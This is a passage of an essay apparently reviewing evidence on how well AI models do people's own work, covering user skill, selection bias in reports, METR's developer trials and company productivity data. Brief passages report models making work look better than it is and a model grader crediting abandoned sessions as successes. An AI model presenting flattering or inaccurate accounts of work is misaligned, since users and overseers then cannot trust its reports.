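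Another way to rerun a failed task is to give the model a way to check its own output. Ho's GATE website is a good candidate, because Claude had the original page to compare its copy with. A scaffold could make the model try several hundred parameter settings on both pages and keep working until the numbers agreed. If that produced a correct copy, the first attempt failed largely because the model lacked such a check. Ho's newsletter article is a worse candidate, because a model could test the article's claims against the survey data but has no such test for stilted prose.

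A reader objected in the comments that these long tasks may not be long in the relevant sense. Suppose an employer could hire any number of people, each of whom works on the project for only a few days and knows little about the rest of it. To rebuild an existing program, each newcomer could pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, fix that fault and check that nothing else broke. The team would finish years' worth of work in stints of a few days. It would also make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain, which is roughly how AI's attempts turn out. Measured by how long each person would need to work, the model's horizon might be a few days or a week, and its success would be weak evidence about work that is hard to divide.

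Greenblatt broadly agreed, and accepted that the horizon could be only a few days when measured this way. He replied that he was not assuming unlimited labour, since his estimates let the model spend between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. He also argued that a short horizon could matter more on the new measure than on the old one. A model that equals a succession of people who each stay for a week could speed up AI research a lot, while a model that can only do separate one-week tasks would matter much less. Models may also be better than people at taking over work from one another, because they quickly absorb what their predecessors wrote down.

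The objection seems right about what the successes can predict. Patel's editors are valuable because they remember months of small corrections, and a series of strangers would do his transcripts badly, however many he hired. So Greenblatt's software results don't contradict Patel's failure. To tell which case a task resembles, a person can ask whether a series of competent temps could do it, each working from the last one's notes.

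Another comment concerned reliability. If a long task has many independent steps, each with the same small chance of failure, then the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time should be about 6.6 times (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9) the length at which it succeeds 90% of the time. Greenblatt expected a far larger ratio, with years or decades at 50% by the end of 2026 but only hours or days at 90%. The commenter suggested that some tasks contain a trap, a step that needs taste or a new idea, and Greenblatt agreed that models struggle with part of some tasks. Repeated runs can help find such traps, since a task that the model fails every time, like the one in the Rails tests, may contain one.

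### How much the user's skill matters

Users can lack knowledge of the subject or practice with AI. The largest body of evidence on subject knowledge is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never written code can rate as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong.

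A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved the session's aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%.

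Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, so experts choosing easier work doesn't fully explain the gap in success between them and novices. But the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes well for other reasons may make its user look more expert. Experts may also run more tests, which leaves more evidence that counts as verification. When partial successes are included, the gap is proportionally smaller, with rates of 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher.

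Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and people who hand over their own work are usually well past that. Patel knows what a good transcript looks like and Ho knows what Epoch AI publishes, so a lack of subject knowledge probably didn't cause their failures. They could still have been bad at getting work out of a model, a skill that *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls "AI interaction competence" and that includes checking output and refining requests over several rounds.

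People with more AI experience tend to get better results. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points when both groups were doing the same narrow task, and about 4 with further controls for model, country and type of use. Some of the gap may exist because people who found Claude useless have presumably left. Even if practice explains all of it, 4 points is not enough to turn most failures into successes.

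Thorgeirsson (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, gave 100 students programming tasks to do entirely by instructing a model in ordinary language. Students who wrote better did better, and so did students with higher achievement in computer science, even after controlling for general cognitive ability. This seems to conflict with the small gap Anthropic found between occupations. The results may differ because Thorgeirsson chose the tasks, while Claude Code users choose their own and can avoid what they don't understand. A trial on one's own work also fixes the task in advance.

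#### Experiments with training

Training experiments avoid the problem that people otherwise choose whether to become skilled users. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use one after about ten minutes of training. Access without training did not improve performance. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than untrained students with access, and more of them used the model (41% compared with 26%).

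Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, not by making existing users better at it. But if the extra 15% of students accounted for the whole gain, each would have gained 0.27 / 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades, which gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Probably training helped in other ways too, or the measured gain was partly luck. Chen and Bao report wide margins of error. Still, a person who says that AI failed at legal analysis may have barely used it.

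More instruction is not always better. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap who all had Microsoft's Copilot. Some pairs had to talk through a plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. Their documents were worse than those of pairs who worked however they liked, and many of them produced no document. In an individual task, training people to treat AI as a "thought partner" was associated with better documents, but the difference appeared only among the best ones.

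The procedure may not have caused the poor result. Among the participants assigned to it whom Farach and colleagues could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 did what the procedure required. Everyone with the special procedure and training also worked in the afternoon, while everyone else worked in the morning. Anyone who tests an elaborate scaffold can easily mistake a failure of the scaffold for a failure of the model.

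Training that isn't about AI can still improve the work. In OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), an experiment with more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT made assignments better and more coherent, and an exercise in causal reasoning had a separate, complementary benefit. So if a "skilled user" reruns a task and succeeds, the skill may have been clear thinking about the problem rather than skill with AI.

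#### Old prompts on new models

A pair of experiments with 3,750 participants measured how much of the gain from a new model depends on the user. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, people used either DALL-E 2 or its successor DALL-E 3, two of OpenAI's image generators. The researchers then ran the prompts written for the old model on the new one. If Q(model, prompt) is the quality of the result, the total gain splits into two parts:

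Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

Part of the gain from a new model appears even when the prompts stay the same. The rest comes from people changing their prompts to suit it. When the task was to copy a given picture as closely as possible, each part was about half of the gain. When the task was to design a logo, over 90% came from the model and only about 7% from the prompts. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts automatically substantially reduced the gain in the copying task and slightly improved the logos.

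These experiments tested image generators, and the older one dates from December 2023, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent that works for hours, though the method does. Repeating a failed trial with the same instructions may underestimate what the new model can do, and a second run with revised instructions shows what the first one missed. Ho's article has a fixed list of requirements but also needs taste, so it falls between the copied picture and the logo.

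#### When the user makes the result worse

A model sometimes does better alone than a person does using it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little background in the field, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those who could use several leading models of mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the people using them, so those people missed correct answers that the models could have given them.

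During a trial, the user can give the model the brief without further guidance and compare the result with the version they guided. If the unguided version is better, the guidance was the problem. But guidance can also help a lot. Greenblatt expects large gains when a person spends 15 minutes giving the models tips every day or so, because they often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project. However, he did not find them especially good at using advice.

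*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a failure clearly caused in part by the models' limits. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for analysis. The models frequently gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents, though a more skilled user might have caught some of these errors. People with AI sent in their first request for materials sooner than people with only the internet, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think that the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped.

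### Why a success proves more than a failure

A failed attempt shows only that one user and set-up did not get the task done, whereas a verified success shows that the model can do it, even if other users fail. One person's success can therefore change how everyone else's failures should be interpreted. If someone gets Opus 4.5 to write an article that Ho would publish, from the same material and without supplying the analysis, then Ho's own failure with Opus 4.5 was a failure of elicitation.

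Greenblatt found that models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially where checking is difficult. Working with them often felt like good progress until he discovered how much was missing. A person who has read only the model's summary has seen an apparent success, which proves much less than a verified one. Even a verified success may come from a model that succeeds in only one run in ten, which is not enough for an employer who needs the work every week.

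A success also shows only what somebody checked. Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, almost entirely without human help. Greenblatt counts this as roughly a year of work for one person. A critic in the comments put it at more than a month and complained that the compiler was over 100,000 times slower than an established one. Greenblatt replied that this was unsurprising, since the compiler did no optimisation, and that nobody had presented it as a full replacement. Both can accept that Claude can write a working compiler, but it would take a separate test to show whether Claude can write one that programmers would switch to.

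The more alternative explanations a tester rules out, the better a failure is as evidence of the model's limits. Missing tools or context are less likely to explain the failures that Hong and colleagues found than to explain Ho's, though a second attempt or a round of comments might still have fixed some of the work. Strictly, Ho found that in under an hour, and with two rounds of his comments, Claude Opus 4.5 did not write an article he would use. That finding is less striking than "AI can't write my articles", but it would still be true if a later attempt succeeded.

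## Which people and tasks are missing from the reports

Ho chose his three tasks partly because he expected them to be hard for AI. Someone equally careful who chose three easy tasks could have reported three successes. A *selection effect* is a bias that arises when the people or tasks observed differ systematically from those left out. Published accounts of self-delegation are subject to several, because people decide whether to try AI, how long to persist, what work to give it and whether to tell anyone. Some of these choices make AI look better than it is and others make it look worse, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

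### Who tries, and who keeps trying

Many people have no attempt to report. Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup study in which about half of US employees used AI once a year or not at all. The other half are not a random sample. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) has unusually good data on this because its sample of Microsoft software engineers includes those who were free to start using a coding agent called Copilot CLI but never did. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used it as they were if none did. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it.

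Engineers may copy their colleagues, or similar engineers may work together, and the data can't separate the two. Either way, people who try AI early probably have work that suits it and somebody nearby to ask for help, so their reports should make AI look more useful than an average colleague would find it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying if they used the agent on at least five of their first 14 days. Engineers who had already used Copilot inside their code editor were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of staying were 12 to 15% lower. They may have gone back to a tool they knew, so quitting doesn't always mean the model failed.

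Other users quit quickly. *New Worker Woe* (2026), an article from the consultancy Korn Ferry, cites a study in which the typical user expects a satisfactory answer within two prompts and gives up after the fourth. Ho, by contrast, made about forty comments on one article. If a user publishes a failure after four prompts, the report will often understate what the model can do.

When dissatisfied users quit silently, the reports skew in AI's favor, because only satisfied users remain to be counted. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its March comparison of newer and longer-term users. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of software developers, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had increased their productivity. A developer with more than ten years' experience who had stopped using AI gave a different account, which a survey of current users would have missed.

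People who quit also tend to keep the opinion they left with. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks two groups are talking past each other. One tried a free version of ChatGPT and remembers its silly mistakes, and the other uses the newest paid agents for programming, mathematics and research. Someone who stopped testing in 2025 may still say in late 2026 that AI can't do their job, and this makes timelines too long. People whose attempts succeeded are less likely to have outdated opinions, since they have a reason to keep using the models.

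### Which tasks they choose

People mostly give AI the work they expect it to do well. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and compared this with the time the staff had spent. The staff appeared to be between 1.5 and 13 times faster with AI.

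METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much AI helped, partly because the sessions leave out everything the staff did without Claude. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude, four times faster than by hand, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the researcher is 2.5 times faster overall. Failed attempts are another problem, because the model tended to count work as successful when a user left without complaining, even though METR had told it to give no credit for work that the user rejected or abandoned.

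Someone looking for the limits of AI makes the opposite choice, as Ho did, and the results understate how useful AI would be over a whole week's work.

### Programmers, writers and people with something to sell

Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users for its June *Economic Index* report and matched about 9,700 of them to their usage data. Roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematics, which account for 4% of US employment. Managers made up 23% of respondents but only 7% of US employment, while drivers, builders and food workers were under-represented. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied.

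A sample with too many programmers can overstate the average time AI saves. Suppose AI saves programmers 40% of their time and everyone else 10%. The average saving is 19% in a sample with 30% programmers, but about 11% in a workforce with 4% programmers.

Reports from programmers probably make AI look more capable across the economy than it is. Karpathy argues that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and more slowly in fields such as writing and consulting. Writers are prominent because they can easily publish an account of a failed attempt. Patel, Ho and Markianos publish for a living, and they tested AI on transcripts, articles and news items. Many of the detailed failures therefore come from writing, where models improve slowly, and many of the impressive successes come from programming, where they improve fast. A forecaster who reads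 both kinds of report still learns little about how well AI can do the work of accountants or nurses.

Reported gains also vary with seniority. Among US employees who use AI at least a few times a year, Gallup found that 21% of leaders reported an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of people who don't manage anyone. Leaders usually speak for a company, so its public statements may describe the staff who gain most.

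Many people who publish results have a stake in them. Murphy-Hill and his co-authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and they say this may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. But sellers don't always gain from making AI look successful. Another article in Fortune (2026) covers a survey of 3,750 executives and employees, in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. The survey came from WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP. WalkMe sells products that help staff use the software their employer has bought.

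Staff at AI companies may own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. They can also often use unreleased models for free, so other people may not be able to reproduce even their real successes. Employees elsewhere have reasons to exaggerate too. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reports that most developers fear losing their job if they don't use AI.

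Sceptics gain from failures in much the same way. A critic can write an article about a bad AI draft, and a professional may find the draft reassuring. People may also favour conclusions they have already published. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work, METR staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew of METR's earlier finding that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR weakly favours the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but says they may also have overcorrected or do different work.

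The survey also had selection problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts replied far more often. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Successes without a count of attempts

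The tendency to leave failures unreported is particularly well documented in mathematics. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote in January that people who try AI on an open problem and get nowhere have little incentive to say so, and that reports of failure spread less than reports of success. He praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording failures as well as successes on the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where the success rate was only one or two per cent.

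That same month, GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of these problems, in what Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. This is compatible with a low success rate, because with more than 600 problems open, a rate of one or two per cent would give 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a headline every few weeks.

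In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, they fixed a list of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

This list is also selective, because Bloom chose what he considered the hardest and most interesting of 652 open problems. AI had already solved some famous problems, including Erdős's unit distance problem in May, so those could not appear on the list. The 3% is useful for comparing models on the same problems, but it is not the rate at which AI solves open problems in general.

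### METR's late-2025 experiment

A randomised trial prevents people from choosing which of their submitted tasks to do with AI, but they can still withhold tasks or decline to take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in an experiment that METR began in August 2025.

METR's experiment was a follow-up to a trial from early 2025 in which AI had made experienced developers slower. The 57 developers, ten from the earlier trial and 47 new recruits, had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). They submitted a description of each task before starting it. The task was then randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI, and the developer did the work and recorded how long it took. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks in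 143 code repositories.

When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. They account only for chance variation among the tasks in the experiment, so they would be no wider if the developers had kept half of their work out of it.

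Some people posted online that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects this misreading. The figure comes from ten people, and METR called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

Its main reason was that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The experiment therefore missed the developers who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, though METR thinks that only a minority of tasks were missing. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, because doing them would be so painful if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. AI would save 90% of the time on such issues, but the results could not include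 that saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers, especially those who would find working without AI most tedious. METR believes, however, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Recording time had also become harder. A developer who starts an agent often works on something else until it finishes, and may not know how many of those minutes to count. Counting them all makes AI look slow. The design also had developers complete issues one at a time, while some people now run several agents at once. In METR's analysis of its staff's sessions, the person who appeared to save the most time also ran the most agents in parallel.

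Some tasks are missing because developers did not finish them after random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. If they dropped the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low, and the study would underestimate how much time AI saves. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce equally good work.

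METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

#### An independent reanalysis

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to examine how much the effect varied. TFD estimates a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample. Before the random draw, developers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developer who seemed to benefit most had a speed-up of 25%.

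TFD then roughly guessed the effect of the missing cases by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent, and that these resembled the ones that gained most. The two kinds of task differ by 7 points, so the missing tasks would have a speed-up of about 13%. Averaging that with the observed 6% gives roughly 10%. For the best developer, the same adjustment averages 25% with 32%, which gives about 28%. The midpoint of 10% and 28% is 19%, and TFD gets 20% using unrounded numbers.

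TFD warns that no such calculation can correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing cases. It does not offer 20% as a best guess. It picked the one-hour threshold partly because that produced larger differences, and it deliberately favoured high values elsewhere.

The true figure could be lower because the estimate assumes that half of the tasks are missing, which goes further than METR does, and that every absent developer gains as much as the best of the 57, which is generous. Developers also predicted their savings poorly, since even the tasks on which they expected to save an hour or more showed a speed-up of only 12%. But the figure could also be higher, because those were tasks they were willing to risk doing by hand. Issues that take two hours with AI and 20 without are very different, and a few of them would raise the average a lot.

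### Ten tasks, three of them withheld

The bias can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. She submits seven to a trial, where AI cuts the time they take by 5%, and withholds three on which AI would cut it by 75%. The measured saving is 5%, but AI would save 26% across all ten tasks.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
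| Seven submitted | 14 | 13.3 | 5% |
| Three withheld | 6 | 1.5 | 75% |
| All ten | 20 | 14.8 | 26% |

The trial correctly measures a saving of 5% on the tasks it contains. Over all her work, AI saves 5.2 of 20 hours, or 26%. If *w* is the share of her hours that she withholds, *s* the saving on submitted tasks and *u* the saving on withheld ones, then

true saving = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *u*

The trial measures *s*. The developer could report *w* from her records, but *u* is a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on it. The true figure is about 7% if AI saves 12% on the withheld tasks, and about 31% if it saves 90%. Adding more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate of *s* more precise but provide no information about *u*.

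Suppose she never joins a trial but posts online that AI cut her time by 75% on the three tasks that went well. That figure is accurate for those tasks but almost three times her true saving. Another developer who found AI useful on only one task in ten could also post that it cut his time by 75%, although he saved only 1.5 hours, or 7.5%, over all ten tasks. Readers can't tell the two developers apart unless both say how many tasks they tried.

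### What refusing to work without AI shows

A developer who turns down paid work rather than do half of it without AI clearly prefers working with AI, and probably expects it to help. That expectation is some evidence that AI does help, since experienced developers know their own work. If the pay stayed the same and more of them refused with each new generation of models, that would suggest the models were becoming more useful.

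The refusal does not show how much time AI saves, or even that it saves any. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Developers may also want AI because it makes work less tiring. One participant in the second experiment compared doing too much the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. A ride can be worth having even when traffic makes it no faster than walking. Someone who has stopped writing code by hand may also have become slower at it, and so will miss AI more.

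Pay also makes refusals harder to interpret, because someone who refuses at $50 an hour might agree at $150, and METR changed the pay while the models were improving. Surveys that ask what people would pay for AI have a different weakness, because respondents don't have to pay it. The median participant in METR's survey would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because Claude had to estimate the salaries, the answers varied enormously, and employers rather than workers receive most of the value. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar hypothetical choice between AI access and a 10% raise. METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

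A refusal is very weak evidence about self-delegation in particular, because a model can save a developer time and still fail every task she tries to hand over in full.

### Getting the missing cases back

METR is considering several changes to its design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade reluctant developers to take part. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding their own tasks. METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, but that would deter even more of the people who refuse to work without AI and would make a real effect harder to detect.

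Someone testing their own work has an easier problem, because they don't have to recruit anyone. The first precaution is to register the attempts before writing any prompts, by sending a colleague a dated list of the tasks, the model, the budget and the acceptance standard, and promising to report on every item. This makes it awkward to forget the failures later, or to publish only the failures.

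The second is to choose tasks at random from a work log. Drawing from a numbered list of last month's tasks would give a two-minute email the same chance as a two-day report. To find out how much working time AI could take over, it is better to draw random half-hours from the calendar and test whatever task filled each one, so that long tasks come up more often. A task that is too confidential to give to a model should stay on the list as untried, because replacing it with a more convenient one would reintroduce selection bias.

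Abandoned attempts belong in the results too. If someone registers ten tasks, of which four succeed, three fail and three are abandoned, leaving out the abandoned ones gives a success rate of four in seven, or 57%. Including them puts the rate anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they would have ended. The time spent on them counts as well. If a person spends half an hour prompting a model, gives up and then does the two-hour task by hand, AI has made that task take 25% longer.

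## What experiments and company data have measured

In July 2025, a month after Patel wrote about his transcripts, METR published a trial of AI tools with experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) estimated that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The tools are now old, and later evidence, including METR's own flawed follow-up, points to a speed-up. The trial still matters for judging people's reports of handing their own work to AI, because the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

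### METR's trial of early-2025 AI

The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. As in METR's later experiment, they listed their own tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI, before a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

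Because the programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, the trial measured *old-task uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes people at the tasks they did before they had it. The estimate is 1 / 1.19, or 0.84. Several earlier field studies counted lines of code or *pull requests*, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for review. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for instance by writing longer code.

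Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The programmers could tell a long task from a short one, since their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they had the effect of AI backwards. They never did the same task both ways, so they had nothing to compare their impression with. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

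This is a serious problem for anyone who reports that a model "saved me hours", but less so for Ho, who could compare the finished article with his standard and didn't need to guess how long the alternative would have taken.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it even where it slowed them down.
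- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on tasks in which they were already expert.
- The projects were old and large, with over a million lines of code on average.
- The models were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line has to stay so that older software keeps working.

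The samples behind these explanations are small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them. Still, the programmers' familiarity with their projects is independent of the model, and a newcomer to the same project might have worked faster with the same version of Claude than without it.

The sample was small, at 16 people, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before, though Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The choice of tasks is harder to defend. METR asked for tasks of no more than two hours, and one participant admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He or she also left out large, open-ended new projects, on which AI might have helped more,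 and thought it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later.

The paper also reports preliminary tests that are more informative about the model itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent on several of the same projects, could often write the core of the required change correctly, but it typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. So a model from the generation that slowed these experts down could already do much of some of their tasks by itself.

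### Newer trials and other kinds of work

The most recent experiment gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

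That figure is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. To know how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps, which this comparison doesn't measure. The task also suits AI unusually well, since the model can time the script after every change. Greenblatt found that models do best on work they can check for themselves.

Earlier trials in software mostly found gains. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave Google engineers one complex task and found that those with AI finished sooner. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined field experiments at three companies that gave some programmers an AI assistant for completing lines of code. Programmers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval roughly 6% to 46%). Less experienced programmers gained more, which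 fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people were already expert. However, Murphy-Hill and colleagues list some field experiments that found no significant change in merged pull requests.

Two trials measured effects of AI assistance other than how quickly people finished the initial task. Borg (2025) describes an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional programmers, in which some added a feature to a web application with AI and some without. Other participants then developed the results further without AI. Neither their speed nor the quality of their code differed significantly between the two kinds of starting code, so the experiment did not support the fear that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. In the other trial, Anthropic had 52 engineers learn a new programming library, some with AI and some without. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools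 could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, those with AI finished only marginally sooner and then scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the rest.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports the largest trial in office work, which covered 66 firms. Half of the workers received Microsoft's Copilot in the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. The average saving for everyone with access, including people who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours. That average is the better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, though a willing user's saving is likely to be closer to 3.6 hours. Time in meetings did not change significantly, probably because one worker can't shorten a meeting alone.

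#### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether AI helps with physical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through five tasks, including growing cells and copying DNA. They received no instruction apart from safety and AI training. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

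Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is too few successes to establish much either way. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. In a post hoc pooled analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

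AI helped much more with the biology problems that Zhang and colleagues gave novices at a computer, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models were of a similar age, but the problems required no hands-on laboratory work. The laboratory trial's record of steps shows that people with AI tended to get further before they failed. If the trial had recorded only who finished, it would have looked like evidence that AI was useless.

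| Experiment | People and work | AI and dates | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, pilot | One research task, eight hours | Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, 2026 | 1.8 times faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6 |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices, laboratory tasks | Leading models, June to August 2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks; 6.6% without AI |
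| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, 246 of their own tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | 19% more time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one set task | Google's internal tools, summer 2024 | About 21% less time |
| *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* | 7,137 office workers, normal work | Microsoft 365 Copilot, September 2023 to October 2024 | 1.3 fewer hours a week on email |
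| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers, normal work | Code completion, older than GPT-4-class tools | 26% more completed tasks |

### A company that doubled its output

Company records cover far more people than trials do, and for longer, but they lack random assignment. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The share that colleagues merged fell only from 91% to 85%.

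To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. Better models and automatic reviewers may have caused it, or something unrelated to AI, so they put the total effect of AI between 1.5 and 2.09 times. It is more certain that AI raised output than by how much, because some alternative methods gave much smaller estimates of the effect of starting to use it.

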